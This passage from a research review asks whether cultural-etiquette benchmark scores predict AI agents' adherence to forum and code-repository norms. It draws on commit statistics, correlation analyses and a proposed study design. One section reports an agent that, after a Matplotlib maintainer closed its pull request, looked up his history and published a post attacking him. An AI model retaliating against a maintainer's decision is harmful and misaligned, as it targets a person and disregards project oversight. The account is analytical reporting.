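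The researchers analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories that contained files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. In repositories where agents were more active, the figures were 36% and 28%. The other commits may include some work by agents, because the researchers could recognise an agent only if the commit named it as an author or co-author.

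The higher average suggests that agents have a general preference for mocks, but not that they ignore each project's practice. Suppose there are two projects with equal numbers of test commits. In one, human contributors rarely use mocks, and in the other they often do. Two very different agents could produce the same average:

| Share of test commits that add mocks | Project A | Project B | Average |
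|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 10% | 42% | 26% |
| Agent that ignores local practice | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Agent that partly follows it | 20% | 52% | 36% |

The first agent follows the same default habits in every project. The second uses too many mocks in both projects but clearly responds to the difference between them. Distinguishing the two agents requires checking whether each uses more mocks in projects where other contributors use more.

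Agents often have little written guidance on mocking. Voria and colleagues cite a survey of 300 popular repositories in which 249 had context files with test commands, while advice on mocking was much rarer. In most of these projects, an agent would have to infer the norm from existing tests. Hora and Robbes recommend that developers write the norm down, although agents don't reliably follow context files.

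Agents also tend to combine several changes in one pull request. Watanabe and colleagues classified samples of the merged pull requests and found that 39.9% of those by agents had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of those by people. Often the agent had added tests along with a feature or a bug fix, as many projects require. But combining changes can also break a project's norms. Larger submissions take longer to review, and one maintainer in Ehsani and colleagues' sample asked for "smaller granular PRs".

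### The dispute at Matplotlib

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib. Shambaugh, the maintainer who closed the pull request, gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts. The agent gave its own account on its blog in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). The two accounts match on the main events but differ on who was in the right.

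The agent had replaced one way of combining arrays of numbers with another, and reported that this cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. It was responding to an issue labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the pull request, explaining that the issue was "intended for human contributors". Within two hours of submitting its change, the agent had looked up his past contributions, published a post accusing him of gatekeeping, and linked to it from the closed pull request. It later published an apology.

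Shambaugh gives two reasons for closing the pull request. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the work for its volunteer maintainers. He had also reserved this issue for a beginner to learn from, and had spent longer describing the problem than fixing it would have taken.

A newcomer could have found only part of this in the contribution guide for version 3.10.5 of Matplotlib. Under the guide, people who use AI tools should understand their changes fully and be able to explain them. It describes good first issues as "particularly suited for new contributors" but doesn't reserve them for humans. Shambaugh told the agent that the project's guidelines or the comments on the issue would have led it to the right conclusion. The guidelines may have become more explicit between that version and February.

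The agent's first mistake was therefore probably to miss the norm or misjudge its scope. It was literally a new contributor, but not the kind the label was for. In its apology, Rathbun promised to "do better about reading project policies", which suggests it hadn't read them. This is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible apology without an accurate record of what it did.

The attack on Shambaugh was a different kind of failure, and it is not evidence of whether the agent could learn Matplotlib's conventions. By then the agent knew the reason for the closure, because Rathbun quotes it and argues that maintainers should judge code on its merits. The norm against personal attacks is also one of the eight that almost every large subreddit enforced, and any model that can pass an etiquette test has surely encountered it.

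The agent's instructions may explain more. Shambaugh reproduces a file that described the agent's personality and that the agent could edit. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to back down when it is right. But it also includes instructions to read documentation and not to be an "asshole", so it was hardly an order to attack. The anonymous operator says that he didn't tell the agent to attack Shambaugh or read the post before it appeared, and that after the negative reaction he told it only to "act more professional".

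Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The operator also says he switched between models from several companies, so even if all those models had cultural benchmark scores, nobody could say which score to compare with the agent's behaviour.

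The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they wouldn't have merged it no matter who submitted it. Researchers who recorded only one main reason per rejection would have to choose among a technical fault, the policy on AI and the purpose of the issue.

Other communities have different rules. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* rejects AI-generated solutions to good first issues because an AI tool can't benefit from the learning opportunity. An agent that submitted one would have missed or ignored an explicit written rule, which leaves much less room for misunderstanding. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* permit some uses of AI, and maintainers may close an unhelpful pull request whether or not anyone used AI to write it. Rathbun's argument about merit is closer to Python's policy than to Matplotlib's,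 although Python also expects contributors to review AI output before submitting it.

### AI-written comments in discussions

Projects also have norms about discussion, which are closer to a forum's norms. The 3.10.5 version of Matplotlib's guide tells people to be wary of posting AI output as comments on GitHub or the project's own forum, because such comments tend to be formulaic and have little substance. Another copy of the guide says not to post such output at all. A useful AI-written comment might be acceptable under the first wording but not under the second, so an agent that had read only the first would misjudge what the second allows.

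Where no rule exists, members may disagree about whether an agent should take part. Under one of Shambaugh's posts, a commenter who claimed to be an AI agent posting through its human owner wrote a polite and relevant response. One reader dismissed it as AI-generated "slop", and another replied that it was worth reading. Nobody can tell from the page whether an AI wrote the comment. If one did, the agent met the usual expectations about tone and relevance, and the first reader objected to its being an AI.

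Bans on AI-written posts make it harder to use moderators' decisions to measure how well agents adapt to forums. If a subreddit has such a ban, its moderators may remove an agent's comment that satisfies every other rule. The removal shows that they identified the comment as AI-written, and perhaps that the agent missed or ignored the ban, but not that the agent misunderstood how members talk to each other.

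AI-written comments are also harder to identify than agents' commits. Hora and Robbes checked 500 commits they had attributed to agents and found no errors, because the commits named the agents. A Reddit comment usually has no such label, and a ban on AI-written comments gives people a reason not to add one. Moderators are more likely to notice AI-written comments that sound out of place, so a sample of removed comments would leave out many that fit in well. A fairer test would follow openly identified agents in forums that allow them, and compare how often moderators remove their comments and human newcomers' comments for breaking the forums' rules.

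## Whether one score predicts the other across models

No published study appears to have given the same set of models both a cultural adaptation benchmark and a test of forum or repository norms, which would directly test whether one score predicts the other. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no such study of forums. The search for repository studies was less thorough, but the main studies of coding agents' compliance with project norms include no cultural test. GPT-5.6 Luna has taken both kinds of test in separate studies, but one model isn't enough to show a correlation. Field records are little help because they rarely identify the model behind an agent, let alone its scores on a cultural test.

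The remaining evidence is indirect. Some of it shows how closely two tests can agree because of general ability alone, and some shows how closely cultural tests, or the parts of a single test, agree with each other.

### How much general ability explains

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on AI safety tests correlate with general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and put each benchmark on the same scale. They scored each model's general ability using the weighted combination of benchmarks that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared this score with each safety test using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

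In the table, a higher score on a test always means safer behaviour.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday ethical norms | 0.82 |
| BBQ, facts supplied | Answering questions about stereotyped groups from the text | 0.77 |
| BBQ, facts missing | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
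| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

ETHICS correlated with general ability more strongly than the 12 ability benchmarks typically correlated with each other (0.68 on average). An etiquette question resembles an ETHICS question because both ask for a verdict on an everyday scene. An agent's conduct in a repository is more like MACHIAVELLI, where a model has to behave well while pursuing a goal. The two halves of BBQ also suggest that stating a rule may turn an etiquette question into a test of reading comprehension. But Ren and colleagues didn't include a cultural adaptation benchmark, and they warn against predicting correlations from resemblances like these. Their models are also from 2024 or earlier.

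Suppose that a cultural test and a forum test correlate at 0.6 across models, and that they correlate with general ability at 0.8 and 0.7. The partial correlation, which is what remains after one allows for general ability, is then

```
(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.04 / 0.43 = 0.09
```

These figures are invented, but they show how much an etiquette score would help a moderator choose a model. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and the moderator compares two random models, the one with the higher etiquette score will also do better on the forum test about 70% of the time. Choosing the model with more general ability would be right about 75% of the time. If the two models have equal general ability, choosing by etiquette score would be right only 53% of the time.

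General ability can also hide a link between etiquette scores and good conduct during tasks. Suppose ability correlates at 0.8 with etiquette scores but at −0.5 with conduct. Ability alone would then produce a correlation of −0.4 between the two. If the observed correlation were zero, the partial correlation controlling for ability would be 0.77, so researchers who reported only the raw figure would miss a strong link.

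The correction depends on measuring general ability well. If a fifth of the variation in the ability measure is noise, two tests that each correlate with true ability at 0.8 and share nothing else will have a partial correlation of 0.26 instead of zero. This could be mistaken for a modest skill at handling norms.

It is also unclear what the usual methods for measuring general ability capture. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor these methods extract is often a stand-in for a model's size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores, with some measurement error. On a public leaderboard's results, this model fitted better than one without size and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than methods based on scaling laws.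 A study of norms that corrects only for something like size could leave in other broad differences between models, such as how well they follow instructions.

### Whether cultural tests predict each other

If scores on a cultural benchmark don't predict scores on other cultural tests, they are unlikely to predict how well a model adapts to a subreddit's conventions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of different things (discriminant validity). Only 35% of the reviewed articles compared their benchmark with similar ones, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

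*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined whether a model's alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts its alignment on others. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answered a 24-question values survey from the viewpoint of people in 13 countries, for a total of 65 countries. The survey measures six dimensions, such as individualism. The researchers grouped the countries by their answers on all six dimensions, then repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions. Groupings based on few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance, but agreement rose above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when the researchers used substantially more dimensions.

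Part of this rise is automatic, because five dimensions contain most of the information in all six. Human answers followed a similar pattern, so it isn't unique to models. The experiment also compares countries, so it can't show whether a model that represents one dimension well also represents another well.

Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes to the questions, such as reversing the order of the options, often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Noise of this kind weakens any correlation:

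```
expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)
```

A weak correlation between scores on an etiquette test and a forum test might reflect unreliable tests more than different skills. A test's reliability is how strongly its scores would correlate with scores from a repeat of the same test. If two skills truly correlate at 0.6 but their tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the expected correlation between the test scores is 0.35.

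Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, had six models write children's stories and explain topics such as elections for readers of 193 nationalities. The texts changed with nationality. In one story for an American child, Tommy finds a red apple in a park, while in one for an Indian child, Raj plays near a mango tree. But countries with similar values didn't get noticeably more similar texts. The correlation between similarity in values and similarity in texts was slightly positive with one survey of values and slightly negative with another.

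Bhatt and Diaz conclude that measures of cultural knowledge and measures of behaviour in open-ended tasks do not correlate. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they took countries' values from surveys of people and didn't test how well each model knew those values. They also judged similarity by shared words. That measure depends heavily on names and institutions, which can be quite different in countries with similar values. As in the study of survey dimensions, they compared countries rather than models.

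*AdaCultureSafe* (2026) comes closer because it tests both what models know about cultures and how respectfully they respond. The correlation between the two was near zero in every model tested. GPT-4o mini knew more than the open models but responded less respectfully. However, nearly all the knowledge scores were above 80%, so differences in knowledge could predict little across models. *GYROval* (2026) reports similarly weak correlations, from 0.1 to 0.3, between the values that models express and how they rate the corresponding actions.

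Differences in subject matter may weaken the prediction more than differences in the kind of group. In *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), how closely a model matched a group's consensus depended strongly on the domain of the questions, and different models came closest in different domains. But the ranking of models within each domain stayed broadly the same whether the group came from one culture or several. If this pattern holds more widely, skill at one country's table manners may carry over to another country's table manners much better than to a software project's conventions for commit messages.

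Scores on different cultural benchmarks also seem to depend on different features of the training data. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) compares linguistic features of training data with models' scores after training. For a Mistral model trained on Japanese data, one combination of features correlated at −0.68 with scores on an easy test of cultural knowledge and at 0.74 with scores on a survey of values. The margins of error are very wide, and the correlation with survey scores was much weaker for the Llama and DeepSeek models.

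Even two conditions of the same benchmark may rank models differently. Singh and colleagues give NormAd scores for seven models. Calculated from those scores, the Spearman correlation between accuracy with the rule stated and accuracy with only the country named is 0.50. The neutral scenes account for some of the disagreement. The correlation is 0.61 without them, using the separate test of whether an action follows a norm. With only seven models, though, both figures are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a very strong positive one.

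### When cultural training improves something else

A model can score better after cultural training without having a better grasp of culture. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on values from ten cultures, then had them judge whether texts were offensive, a task close to a moderator's job. After training on the first dataset, drawn from the World Values Survey, a basic Llama model's average F1 score across the ten cultures rose from 23.8 to 27.2, while the score of a version already trained to follow instructions fell from 30.0 to 28.0.

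The share of unusable answers fell in both versions, from 21% to 11% in the second. The researchers conclude that the training improved instruction-following without necessarily improving the models' understanding of cultural values. Adding NormAd scenes to the training data made each culture's model more specialised in its own culture, but the effect on the offensiveness task varied. If some models in a comparison had received such training, their cultural and forum scores might both be higher simply because they had learned to answer in the required format.

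### Correlations within one forum benchmark

Tests of a single forum's norms may not agree with each other either. Lin and Wei don't report how their 17 models' scores on the *CommunityBench* tasks correlate, but one can calculate Spearman correlations from their results. The last row compares two nearly identical tasks. In one, the model picks the community's favourite reply. In the other, it divides approval among the replies and succeeds if it gives the favourite the largest share.

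| Pair of scores | All 17 models | Rough 95% interval | Without DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the favourite, writing | 0.58 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Identifying the subreddit, writing | 0.15 | −0.4 to 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Picking the favourite, identifying the subreddit | 0.60 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Picking the favourite, dividing approval | 0.63 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.58 |

A model's ability to identify a subreddit is a weak predictor of how well it writes there. Its ability to pick replies correlates more strongly with its writing, about as strongly as the two versions of the picking task correlate with each other. Since even near-identical tasks correlate at only about 0.6, a cultural test is unlikely to predict forum scores much better than that.

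DeepSeek-R1 strongly affects these figures. It came first at writing but last at identifying subreddits and fourteenth at picking replies. Asked to divide approval among the replies, it gave the favourite the largest share only 9.6% of the time, although guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. Many of its answers were probably cut off or in the wrong format, because misunderstanding subreddits would not by itself put a model so far below chance. Qwen3-8B, at 13%, may have had the same problem. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills such as formatting separately for this reason.

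The intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 17 models were independent. Six are Qwen models and three are Llama models, and models from the same family tend to have similar strengths. The correlations also include the effect of general ability, so the part specific to community norms could be smaller.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would test the same models on countries, forums and software projects, both with the group's rules stated and with only the group named. It would also include a judging task and an acting task for each kind of group. If models only judged a guest's manners in the country test but prepared a whole pull request in the project test, a low correlation could come from the difference between judging and acting. In the country test, a model might judge a guest's behaviour and also, as an agent, arrange a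 dinner, while in the project test it might judge someone else's pull request and also prepare one.

In the rule-given condition, researchers could randomly assign invented norms, such as "Thank people in private, never in front of the group", to a country, a subreddit or a software project. They could then tell whether models apply the same rule less reliably when it belongs to a small group.

The label-only condition needs real norms, since a model can't recall an invented one. Some should have taken effect after every model's training data ended, such as a subreddit's new rule or a project's new policy on AI contributions. Models can't have memorized these, so a high score would mean only that the new norm matched what models would predict for groups in general. Another version would let agents search the group's pages and past decisions, to test whether they can find and follow the new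 norm. New norms would be harder to find for countries, where table manners, for example, rarely change within a year. New public regulations could be used instead, but they are closer to laws than to social norms.

The answer keys should separate whether a norm applies from whether someone followed it, as Singh and colleagues recommend for NormAd. Borah and colleagues recommend reporting how well models predict disagreement as well as the majority's choice. The scores should also show how much a model changes its answers from one group to another, because a model that always guesses near the average can be roughly right about most countries without adapting to any of them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares four models' estimates with survey answers on 150 everyday scenarios and reports that the models underestimated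 differences between societies by more than half.

To control for general ability, the study would need to measure it in several ways, including coding and instruction-following. A model that can't write a working Jinja filter may fail the project's norm checks for reasons unrelated to norms. The researchers could avoid this by giving every model the same working code and asking it only to turn that code into an acceptable pull request. Every model should also run in the same agent program, with enough tokens to finish its answers. Repeating each test with reworded prompts would show how reliable the scores are.

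Finding enough models is likely to be the hardest requirement to meet. Researchers would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 at the usual significance level, and about 86 for a partial correlation of 0.3. These figures again assume independent models, so several sizes from one family would count for less than the same number of unrelated models. Including old and small models would enlarge the sample, but it would also widen the range of general ability and make correcting for that ability more important.

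With this many scores, some pairs would correlate by chance. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, and a few comparisons would matter most:

| Scores compared, after allowing for general ability | What a strong correlation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Country and project, rule stated in both | Models differ in a general skill at applying norms |
| Country and forum, only the group named in both | Models that know more about countries also know more about forums |
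| Country, only the name given, and conduct in a project whose rules the agent must find | Etiquette scores help to choose a coding agent |
| Judging and acting in the same country | Judgement is a good guide to conduct |

The last comparison helps interpret the one before it. If an agent's judgments about a country's etiquette did not predict how it arranges a dinner there, their failure to predict how well its pull requests follow a project's conventions would not show that project norms are a separate skill.
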